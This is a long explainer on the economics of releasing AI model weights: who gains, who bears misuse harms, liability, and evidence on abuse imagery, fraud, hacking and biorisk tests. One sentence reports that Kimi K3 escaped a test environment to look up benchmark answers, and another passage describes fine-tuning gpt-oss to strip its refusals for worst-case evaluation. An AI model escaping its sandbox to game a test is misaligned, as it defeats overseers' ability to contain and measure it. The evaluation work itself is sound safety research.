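# Who bears the costs of open-weight AI release: the developer's gains, harms to others, liability and insurance

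## Open-weight release and the claim that others bear its costs

An AI model's weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. A developer can also offer hosted access, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people send requests through an app or a programming interface, which allows it to monitor use and stop it. Some companies do both with the same model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) records that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later.

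Researchers in economics and AI policy have argued that companies deciding whether to release a model's weights will do so too often. The company benefits from the release, while much of the harm people do with the model falls on others who had no say in the decision.

### What release changes

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, code and training data anyone may use without restriction. Most models that people call "open source" are not fully open, because their developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data. Some licences, including Meta's for its Llama models, also restrict what users may do. The important step for the question of who pays for harm is the release of the weights, after which the developer no longer holds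 the only copy.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency to President Biden, describes three consequences of releasing a model's weights. Outsiders can customise the model, often by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new examples, which costs far less than building a model from scratch. The developer can no longer see what users do or stop them. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which allows a hospital to keep patient records in-house but also a criminal to work unobserved.

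Other people can customise a model by modifying its released weights, which produces a derivative model. The technique that adapts a model to a minority language can also remove its trained refusal to help with harmful requests.

The developer cannot undo a release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again. A developer can also release a model without a hosting site, as Mistral AI did when it published Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that NTIA notes was designed to prevent control by any one party. A company that finds a flaw in a model it hosts itself can correct it for every user at once. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that after an open release,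 the company can only publish a new version and hope that people switch, and those who exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old one.

Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, so most people who can download its weights cannot run it themselves. Large models also tend to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal takedown requests more effective against them than against small models. Both constraints are weaker for smaller models derived from large ones.

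### External costs, external benefits and competition

A decision has an external cost when it harms others and the decision-maker does not pay for the harm. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the traditional example of a factory owner who weighs the factory's own costs and revenue but ignores the health bills, lost tourism and poorer living conditions caused by its smoke. Because the owner's costs are lower than society's, the factory produces too much. An external benefit is a gain to others that the decision-maker cannot charge for. The usual example is company research, which adds to knowledge that other firms use for free, so companies do less of it than would be good for everyone.

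A published model can harm some third parties and benefit others. It may help someone break into one hospital's network and help someone else defend another hospital's. The developer doesn't compensate the first hospital or charge the second.

Internalising a cost means making the decision-maker bear it. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters an amount equal to the harm they do. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people involved can sometimes reach the same result by bargaining. A landlord beside a polluting factory can pay it to pollute less, and both gain if the payment is more than the factory's lost profit but less than the rise in rents. According to Helbling, such bargaining requires clear property rights, low transaction costs, no uncertainty, and no information that only one side holds. Open-weight release meets these conditions poorly. On the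 day of release, nobody knows who the victims of misuse will be, so nobody can negotiate for them.

That leaves taxes, regulation and the law of damages. CORE Econ's *Air pollution*, part of an economics textbook, traces external effects to missing or incomplete legal rights. Its example is a passive smoker who cannot sue the smoker. How large a developer's external costs are therefore depends partly on the courts.

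Losses to rivals need separate treatment. When a developer gives away something its competitors sell, their prices may fall and they may lose money, though they too had no part in the decision. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect that moves money from one group to another through prices. In *When a Pecuniary Externality Isn't*, Friedman uses the example of a new physician to explain why economists do not normally treat such a loss as a net cost. The newcomer drives down what other physicians can charge, but patients gain what those physicians lose. The common law likewise does not let one firm collect damages from another merely for competing. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) similarly treats licence fees between AI firms as cancelling out when it adds up all firms' profits and consumers' gains.

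Friedman adds that an actor that has arranged to share in what the customers gain is profiting at its rivals' expense, and may go ahead even when the rivals lose more than it gains. A developer that uses a great deal of AI itself, or sells products that cheap AI makes more valuable, is in roughly that position. Such effects also raise a question of fairness. *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities* discusses two philosophers, Richard Endörfer and Hayden Wilkinson, who both concluded in 2022 that the effects are in some sense morally problematic. The argument about open weights, however, concerns the total for society, and a rival's lost sales reduce that total only where nobody else gains what the rival loses.

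### The argument and where it came from

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A developer that publishes a model's weights captures substantial gains.
2. Much of the harm that people do with the model falls on others, who had no part in the decision.
3. Liability for derivative models is weak, so the developer pays for little of that harm.
4. Therefore developers release more than is good for society.

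The argument depends heavily on its premise about liability. If courts made the developer pay for all the harm, it would have to count the victims' losses as its own when deciding whether to release the model, even though the victims were strangers.

A general version of this claim predates the dispute over open weights. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argued that AI's harms are likely to affect third parties, that some are too diffuse to hold a single company responsible, and that others will fall on future generations, who cannot penalise anyone. It concluded that companies would invest too little in prevention.

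Seger and colleagues addressed release itself in 2023, but they argued mainly from its dangers. They wrote that some models likely to appear in the near future might be capable enough for the risks of release to outweigh its benefits, and that a release could not be undone. They discussed incentives in their recommendations, where they warned that developers might not adopt safety standards voluntarily and named liability law, licensing and fines among the ways governments could enforce those standards.

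The 2023 pandemic-risk paper *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* proposed mandatory liability insurance for developers who release weights, in order to move the "negative externality costs" of a catastrophe from taxpayers to those who take the risk. NTIA was more cautious in 2024, finding too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be.

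Faivre and Cen (2026) write in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that when companies release frontier models that make cyberattacks easier, the costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and the companies do not fully count those costs when they decide about release and access. Bengio and colleagues likewise judge that developers internalise only some of the potential cost of AI's risks. Both statements cover hosted as well as open models. They support the premise that outside victims bear costs, but they do not establish how much worse the problem becomes once the weights are public.

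Faivre and Cen also reserve the word "externality" for harms, though they acknowledge that beneficial spillovers exist. That is reasonable in a paper about taxes, but in an argument about release it obscures the fact that the three premises leave out what other people gain. Even if all three are true, the conclusion does not follow until someone compares those gains with the harm the developer does not pay for.

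### The incentive gap

Commey, who compares release policies in a mathematical model, writes the objective of a private developer as

U = π − χJ

where π is the developer's profit under a given policy and J is the harm under that policy, summed over the future with later harm discounted. The factor χ (the Greek letter chi) is the internalised share, the fraction of the harm that the developer itself ends up paying for. At χ = 1 it pays for everything, and at χ = 0 for nothing. Staff, standing and leverage over rivals can count towards π if one puts a money value on them.

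The choice between open-weight release and hosted access depends on the differences between them, so π, B and H are all measured relative to hosted access. π now stands for the extra profit that the developer makes by releasing. B is the external benefit, the net gain to everyone else before subtracting harm. It subtracts rivals' losses and adds their customers' gains. H is the extra harm, including the one-time loss from copies that nobody can recall, which Commey counts separately.

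H covers only marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. A dangerous model may therefore have a small H if close substitutes are already available. Bengio and colleagues caution that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large increase in total risk, even when each looks acceptable by itself.

The two valuations are then:

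Value to the developer = π − χH

Value to society = π + B − H

Subtracting the developer's value from society's gives the incentive gap:

(π + B − H) − (π − χH) = **B − (1 − χ)H**

The value of release to society minus its value to the developer equals the external benefit minus the part of the harm that the developer does not pay for. Profit cancels because it appears in both valuations. Release is therefore worth more to society than to the developer when the external benefit exceeds the unpaid harm, and less when it is smaller.

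The figures in the following two cases are invented, and their units are arbitrary. In both cases χ is 0.05, so the developer pays for one twentieth of the harm.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit, π | +40 | −10 |
| External benefit, B | +30 | +60 |
| Extra harm, H | 100 | 20 |
| Harm the developer pays for, χH | 5 | 1 |
| Value to the developer, π − χH | +35 | −11 |
| Value to society, π + B − H | −30 | +30 |
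| Incentive gap, B − (1 − χ)H | −65 | +41 |

In case A, the developer comes out 35 ahead by releasing the model and society loses 30, as the argument predicts. In case B, the developer would lose 11 by releasing, mostly because it would give up revenue from hosted access, so it withholds a model whose release would have left society 30 better off. Liability is equally weak in both cases. Commey describes both failures: excessive release where misuse costs fall on third parties, and excessive restriction where a company earns its money from controlled access.

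A gap does not always produce a bad decision. The developer releases whenever π is greater than χH, while society gains whenever π is greater than H − B. With the harm and benefit of case A, these two tests give different answers for any extra profit between 5 and 70. Above 70, release is good for both the developer and society, although the gap is still −65. With the figures of case B, the tests give different answers between −40 and 1. The developer makes a bad decision only when its extra profit falls within the range for its case. The width of each range equals the size of the gap, so a larger gap leads to bad decisions over a wider range of profits.

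Raising χ changes only the harm term. If the developer in case A had to pay for all the harm, release would leave it 60 worse off, so it would withhold the model, which is better for society. In case B, paying for all the harm would increase the developer's loss from 11 to 30, giving it even less reason to release a model that would leave other people better off.

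## What a developer gains and pays when it releases weights

The argument's first premise is that a developer gains substantially by publishing a model's weights. Those gains add to π, the extra profit from release compared with hosted access, but lost hosted sales reduce it, so π can be negative even when a release brings in users and fame.

Some of a developer's gain from releasing weights is new value, and some is business taken from competitors. Suppose a release earns its developer 40, of which 25 is taken from rivals. The developer counts all 40, but the firms together are only 15 better off. If customers save little, the developer can overvalue release even when nobody misuses the model.

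### Selling the product next to the model

A firm can profit from giving one product away if it sells a complement, meaning another product that people use with it. Suppose a customer will pay up to $10 for an AI service that needs both a model and computing power. If a rival charges $6 for the model, a cloud company can charge at most $4 for the computing. If the cloud company then publishes an equally good model, the rival loses its $6 and the cloud company can charge up to $10. The extra $6 is a transfer from the rival, and new value appears only when a lower total price brings in customers who used to go without. The cloud company may not keep the $6 for long, because other clouds can run the same weights and customers gain as those clouds compete on price.

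Meta was well placed to use this strategy with its Llama models because it earns most of its money from advertising in its own apps. A free model cost it few sales and put pressure on companies that sold access to theirs. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, call Llama a strategic bet on openness, which Meta presented as good for innovation and security and compatible with profit. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, qualified that position in July 2025, writing that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

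Meta made Llama weights widely available through 2025. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and a programming interface (API) but, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, did not release downloadable weights. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Meta then priced Muse Spark 1.1 below its competitors. A company that sells access to a model can lose revenue by publishing the weights, and Meta had little such revenue in the Llama years. Having more revenue to lose could explain the new policy, though Zuckerberg had cited risk as a reason for caution before Muse Spark existed.

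### Becoming the model that others build on

When many companies build on one model, programmers write tools for it and engineers learn how it behaves. The developer hopes these companies will go on to use its later versions and buy its paid services. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models published on that hosting site by August 2026. The count does not measure how many products use these derivatives or how much Alibaba earns from them.

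Rivals can use a standard too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. LlamaFactory, a free training framework, works with more than 100 language models, so an engineer who has learned to adapt one open model may find the next one easier, whoever made it.

The paper's mathematics concerns this tension. It has two periods and three firms. An incumbent developer sells access to its AI model in the first period. A deployer adapts that model into an application and pays the incumbent a fee, w, for each unit of use. In the second period an entrant offers a competing model, and the deployer can switch. The incumbent also chooses its openness, η (the Greek letter eta), which covers documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. To reach application quality Q, the deployer spends

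cQ² / (1 + η)

on adaptation, where c sets the general level of cost. With revenue of θ (theta) per unit of use, the deployer's most profitable first-period quality is

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) / 2c

Use rises one for one with quality, so greater openness and a lower fee both bring more use. As the deployer works with the incumbent's model it learns how to adapt it, which divides its later cost of staying by 1 + kQ₁, where k is the strength of this learning. The incumbent's published material, however, also helps the deployer adapt the entrant's model and divides the cost of switching by 1 + η₁. In the second period both developers charge the same low fee and open their models fully, so the deployer stays when

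kQ₁ ≥ η₁

The incumbent therefore has three strategies worth considering, which the paper calls Harvest, Defend and Dominate. One of the paper's examples sets θ at 5, c at 1, the two possible fees at 2.5 and 0.5, and maximum openness at 1.5. Putting those values into its formulas gives the following results for weak, moderate and strong learning.

| Learning, k | Best strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Deployer's later choice | Incumbent's profit |
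|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | Switches | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Stays | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Stays | 9.0 |

The incumbent's openness falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost more than it is worth, so the incumbent opens its model fully, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave. At k = 0.20, future fees justify keeping the deployer, and the incumbent does so by publishing much less. At k = 0.25, a low fee brings in so much use, and so much learning, that the incumbent can publish a great deal and still keep the deployer.

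A law requiring full openness changes nothing under Harvest and raises total welfare under Defend, but it can lower total welfare under Dominate. There, the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to offer a low fee and charges the high one. If learning is strong enough, the loss in the first period outweighs the gain from easier switching in the second, which the paper calls an openness trap. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to other models.

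Making adaptation cheaper creates new value, while keeping a deployer that would otherwise have moved takes profit from the entrant. The analysis explains why a profit-seeking firm might open one model and close the next, but it cannot determine how large π is. It leaves out deployers that run the weights themselves, rival hosts and the developer's other income, which largely determine whether releasing weights is profitable. It also leaves out harm to outsiders. The paper does not estimate k, but it describes an experiment that could do so by giving application teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing their costs for new tasks on that model and on a rival's.

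### Outside improvements, hiring and goodwill

People who modify a published model may find faults or methods that its developer can use. Moonshot has had such help with Kimi K3. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports, in *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, that the cloud company Modal worked with Moonshot and vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, to support K3 from its first day. DigitalOcean, another cloud company, chose its own hardware, tuned the software and checked the results against Moonshot's benchmarks. This engineering added value, and Moonshot did not have to do all of it.

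Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets people modify the model and sell what they make without having to share their changes, so Moonshot may not receive their improvements. Moonshot also loses information when others run K3, because it can study how people use the model only when it runs on Moonshot's own servers. In its talks with large American cloud companies, the two sides had not yet agreed what usage data Moonshot would receive.

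Publishing can also help with recruitment. Moonshot issued a 47-page technical report with K3, and outside researchers can run the model and judge the work behind it, so its engineers can build a public reputation while employed there. Most of this gain is a loss to the laboratories those engineers would otherwise work for, and society benefits only if they do more useful work at Moonshot. Comparing job applications and accepted offers before and after a release would give a rough measure of the effect, which revenue and download counts cannot.

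The case that releasing weights builds a developer's reputation is stronger, at least for a little-known company. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* recounts that Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed and attracted so little interest that it published the weights of later ones. US programmers gradually adopted those models, and by July 2026 the launch of K3 was on the front page of the *New York Times*. Moonshot also gained some official goodwill from openness, as the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* publicised K3 as a local achievement.

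The rise in sales is harder to attribute to openness. On 18 July, Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, announced that recurring revenue from businesses had multiplied since K3's launch, with the largest one-day increase in the company's history, according to 华尔街见闻's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. Moonshot did not publish the weights until 27 July, so at the time of the announcement customers could use K3 only through Moonshot. The company's promise at launch to release the weights may have helped, but the model's ability is a simpler explanation.

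It is also hard to tell whether investors were reacting to a model or to the decision to publish it. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $35 billion around July 2026. Alibaba's shares gained 7% in Hong Kong after it launched Qwen3.8-Max in August, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). Alibaba announced strong benchmark results at the same time.

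### Charging for a model that anyone can download

Publishing weights lets other companies sell access to the model, and until recently they owed its developer nothing. Willison (2026) notes that Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was a standard permissive licence with one added condition, that very large products display the model's name. The K3 licence keeps a similar rule and leaves internal use free. But a company that sells access to language models must now make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months.

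Almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds that threshold, as Interconnected points out. In August 2026 Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage, but some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements.

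Whether such a share makes up for lost hosted sales depends on Moonshot's profit margin. Moonshot charged about $3 per million input tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads. If a customer moves to an outside host that charges the same, a 30% share brings Moonshot $0.90, and it no longer pays for the computing. Moonshot loses money on the move only if it could have served that customer for less than $2.10 per million tokens. There are other customers it could not have sold to itself, because it had to pause new sign-ups after the launch for lack of computing power and some companies will not send their data to a Chinese firm. Any revenue share from those customers is extra profit, and much of it is new value.

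At least ten outside companies offered K3 by the end of August. Most charged prices close to Moonshot's, although their costs must differ. 华尔街见闻 found no evidence that Moonshot had imposed a common price, but said such similar prices are unexpected when independent hosts compete to sell an open-weight model. Users get less of the gain when these hosts compete less on price.

Alibaba first published the weights of a model in its top Max line in August 2026, with Qwen3.8-Max, but did not publish those of its successor, Qwen4-Max. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports the launch on 16 November. Customers can use Qwen4-Max only through Alibaba's cloud and its other services, while the company plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models, according to the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba also cut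 the price of input tokens by 25% compared with the previous model. The smaller models can spread Alibaba's tools and name while the company earns hosting income from Qwen4-Max.

OpenAI divides its products in much the same way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. That August it released the weights of its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, but kept its flagship models closed.

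### Why the same release pays one developer and not another

A platform company that earns its money from something other than selling access to its model loses the least by releasing the weights. It uses AI throughout its own products, so it benefits if outsiders make its model cheaper to run, and any fall in the price of AI hurts its rivals more than itself. In a related result, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* finds that a firm that owns both the AI model and the application, and runs the application only on its own model, chooses full openness because it doesn't risk losing its customer. Meta became less like this kind of platform company when it began selling access to Muse Spark.

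The gains and losses from releasing weights are more evenly balanced for a cloud provider. Published weights attract customers who need computing power, but those customers can run the model on another company's cloud. Alibaba can also meet demand for its best model from its own data centres, so it gains less than Moonshot would from letting other companies host its model.

A start-up that sells hosted access puts its main source of income at risk when it publishes its weights. It may accept that risk because it lacks customers, computing power or a reputation, as Moonshot did. Open-weight developers can still find paying customers. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026 and $300 million by mid-June, before K3 existed. DeepSeek, which also publishes its weights, took in about 475 million yuan (roughly $70 million) in the first seven months of 2026, ten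 times its revenue for the whole of 2025. The sign of π depends on whether these companies would have earned more with closed models, which cannot be determined from these totals. As a start-up grows, it also has less reason to release weights, because it gains less from further fame and has more hosted revenue to protect.

A non-profit developer may have no hosted sales to lose, and its financial gain from release may also be small, perhaps a better chance of the next grant. If its purpose is to give people useful tools, it will count some of the benefit to others, B, as its own success, which a commercial developer does not have the same reason to do. This brings its valuation of the benefits closer to society's, but not its valuation of the harms, because a charitable purpose does not make it compensate the victims of misuse.

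The first premise therefore holds for some developers at some times. When a developer earns a lot from hosting its model, π may be negative, as in case B, and the developer will then keep the weights private.

### The costs that developers already bear

Lost sales of hosted access are usually the largest cost of release. They don't depend on how much harm the release causes, since a developer loses the same sales whether people use the weights to write poetry or to attack a hospital. The lost sales still discourage release because they lower π.

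Safety work also costs developers money and can make their models less capable. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for dangerous uses before publishing it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, with the weights to follow by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the original K3. Moonshot therefore gave up some of the new model's hacking ability, but the model is still far better at hacking than K3.

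DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts left K3.1 Pro about five points behind it, when it would otherwise have been about five points ahead. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models could do. The cuts were also a sensible way to reduce marginal risk.

The cuts bear on χ, the share of the harm that the developer pays for. A developer for which χ was zero, and which gained nothing else from taking care, would not have spent money on them. Suppose a precaution costs s, reduces harm by ΔH and brings the developer a separate benefit r, such as better relations with a government. It is worth taking when

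χΔH + r ≥ s

or, rearranged, when χ is at least (s − r)/ΔH. If the precaution costs 2 and prevents harm of 20, and r is zero, then χ must be at least 0.1. If r is also 2, the developer would take the same precaution with χ at zero. Moonshot's test scores reveal none of these quantities, so the episode cannot put a number on χ.

There are good reasons to think that r was not zero. The White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and K3 had drawn scrutiny in August, when it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The K3 licence adds to this exposure by requiring large American hosts to sign contracts with the company. Interconnected explains that the US government may find it hard to stop people from downloading weights but can more easily forbid a contract with a foreign firm. Moonshot now has American income that Washington could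 cut off, which gives it a reason to appear careful. But Washington might cut off that income over chips or rivalry with China, and such a penalty would not depend on how much harm K3 does.

Reputation is likely to discipline a developer unevenly. When a model misbehaves in a test, journalists can name the company that made it. A fraud victim may never learn whether the criminal used a model, or which one. The K3 licence requires the largest commercial products to display the model's name, so Moonshot gets credit for popular uses, but a criminal has no reason to display the name. A single value of χ can't capture this difference, because the share of the harm that a developer bears may be appreciable for a spectacular, traceable incident and close to zero for many small ones.

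In the K3 licence, Moonshot AI also disclaims all liability for damage connected with the model. People who download K3 accept that term, but those they might harm have not agreed to it.

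## Harms that fall on people outside the release decision

The argument's second premise is that much of the harm people do with a released model falls on others who had no part in releasing it. A child in a faked photograph had no say in the release, and neither did a hospital whose files an attacker has locked. It is harder to establish how much of this harm involves open-weight models and who pays for it.

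The evidence for these harms varies in strength. Recorded crimes show that people have already suffered harm. Test scores show only that a model could help someone cause harm, and forecasts show only what experts expect. Even when a crime is recorded, it may be unclear which model the offender used, or whether a hosted model would have worked as well.

### Sexual images made without consent

The link between open weights and documented harm is clearest for sexual images. In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and works to remove child sexual abuse imagery, began monitoring AI-generated material in early 2023.

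The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, as the "tool of choice" for offenders who make child sexual abuse images with AI. Offenders can run these models on their own computers, where nobody moderates their requests. Some of the dark-web forums the foundation's analysts monitor ban members who try to use hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the provider might trace them.

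The bans are unusually direct evidence that release adds to the harm, because these offenders would have no reason to avoid hosted models that suited them equally well. However, the evidence covers only particular forums, and other people make sexual images with chatbots and "nudify" apps that run on someone else's servers. An app's operator may have built the service on downloaded weights, in which case the release still contributed to the harm.

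The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as realistic child sexual abuse. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 for 2024 and 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, while still images fell from 6,994 to 4,586. The IWF thinks that several open-source video models released in 2025 may have contributed to the rise in videos. It also warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

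The number of still images has since risen again. The foundation assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Because 2025 was a low year for still images, 2024 is a fairer comparison. The six-month count was about 90% of the total for 2024, so the annual pace was roughly 80% higher than in 2024.

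The Internet Watch Foundation recorded 449,298 abuse images in 2025, and only 1% of them were AI-generated, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. These counts understate how much AI-generated material exists because analysts cannot see what people keep on their own machines or share through encrypted networks. They also do not separate images made with open models from those made with hosted ones.

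Many of the images depict real people. The foundation describes a woman in her twenties, whom it calls Olivia. Her abuser took pictures of her when she was between three and eight years old, and offenders have since used them to train small add-on models that others can download for free. In December 2025, analysts found 202 such models on a single forum, some made to imitate known victims or child actors.

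A 2017 Canadian survey of survivors, done before these tools existed, gives some idea of how the continued circulation of images affects them. Nearly 70% constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had already happened.

Children also report faked sexual images of themselves. Report Remove, a British service for people under 18, received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These figures include images that may have been made with ordinary editing software, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

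The foundation's counts leave out adult victims. In South Korea in 2024, networks on Telegram circulated thousands of faked sexual images of people from the military and from more than 200 schools and universities. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, most of them girls and young women. The case does not establish what part open-weight models played.

Much of the harm falls on victims, who live with fear and have to work to get images taken down. Much of the remaining burden falls on the police and charities. Britain's National Crime Agency has said that the police cannot deal with AI-generated abuse material alone and that industry must "invest its money, expertise and innovation" (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*). Some AI developers pay membership fees to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), but these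 fees do not compensate victims.

### Fraud

Bengio and colleagues find that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how often it happens and how much damage it does remain limited. This finding supports the claim that people outside the release decision suffer harm, but it does not show how much harm open weights add.

Someone who sends money to a fraudster usually bears the loss, unless a bank refunds it, in which case the bank's shareholders or other customers pay. Scams also impose costs on people who never fall for them. A company may have to train its staff to recognise a cloned voice, or call suppliers back before changing their payment details.

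De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that open models let criminal groups personalise deceptive messages and run larger operations at lower cost. This is a judgement about what the models make possible, and it also applies to many hosted models. A hosted service may well write a polite email about an unpaid invoice for a fraudster, because the request looks the same as one from an accountant.

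Open weights probably matter more to large-scale fraudsters. A hosting company might notice one account generating thousands of similar messages, but nobody would see them being written on a private machine. The share of fraud harm that belongs in H, the extra harm from release, therefore depends on how often hosting companies catch such patterns.

### Cyberattacks

Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) links DeepSeek, an open-weight developer, to real attacks. It reports that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop advanced malware.

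It is uncertain how much open weights contributed to the increase. Hackers can run DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights or use them through the company's own servers, and the attacks count towards H only if the weights made a difference. The groups may also have expanded for reasons other than AI, such as new staff or new orders.

The organisation under attack pays to restore its systems, and its customers or patients may lose services or private information. Organisations that escape attack also have to pay for defences, such as offline backups and networks divided into separate parts, which Bengio and colleagues list as useful.

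Most of the other evidence comes from tests. De Gregorio cites an evaluation by MITRE, an American research organisation, in which the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered more than 90% of the questions on offensive hacking. The questions were multiple choice, so they measured knowledge rather than the ability to break into a working network.

More practical tests have given mixed results, and a finding that open models are too weak to matter can go out of date within months. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in July 2026, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. But Constantin reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in October, was far better at hacking than K3 on Moonshot's own test, even though the company had removed hacking material from its training data.

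Forecasts tend to be pessimistic, because attackers need only one weakness while defenders have to protect against all of them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term. In October 2026, China's government proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The poll and the proposed ban are evidence of concern, but they do not document any further attacks.

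### Biological weapons

No harm from biological misuse of open-weight models has been recorded yet, so the evidence consists mainly of tests. The most detailed published pre-release tests of an open-weight model are OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company modified the larger gpt-oss model to make it as dangerous as possible, then measured what it could do.

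They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they made a version that almost never refused harmful requests. They then trained one copy further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions.

OpenAI calls its threshold for concern High. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could already get, in creating known biological threats. The team compared the modified model's results in biology with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model below High, and of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

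| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | Lower | No clear difference |
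| TroubleshootingBench | Solving problems in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests by SecureBio, averaged | Knowledge of pathogens, virology and molecular biology | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

The modified model did better than human experts on the long written answers but worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability that was freely available. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and judged that even the modified model did not reach High in biology or hacking, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

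The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The model scored below o3 on professional-level competition problems, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The team estimated that the modified model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional problems. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system.

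The tests probably exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to the worst case, because OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same extra training. They could also understate it, since a real attacker might have better data or tools than OpenAI's team. Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and a good written answer does not provide the materials or skill to carry out an experiment. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, though SecureBio, an outside non-profit, helped run some of the tests.

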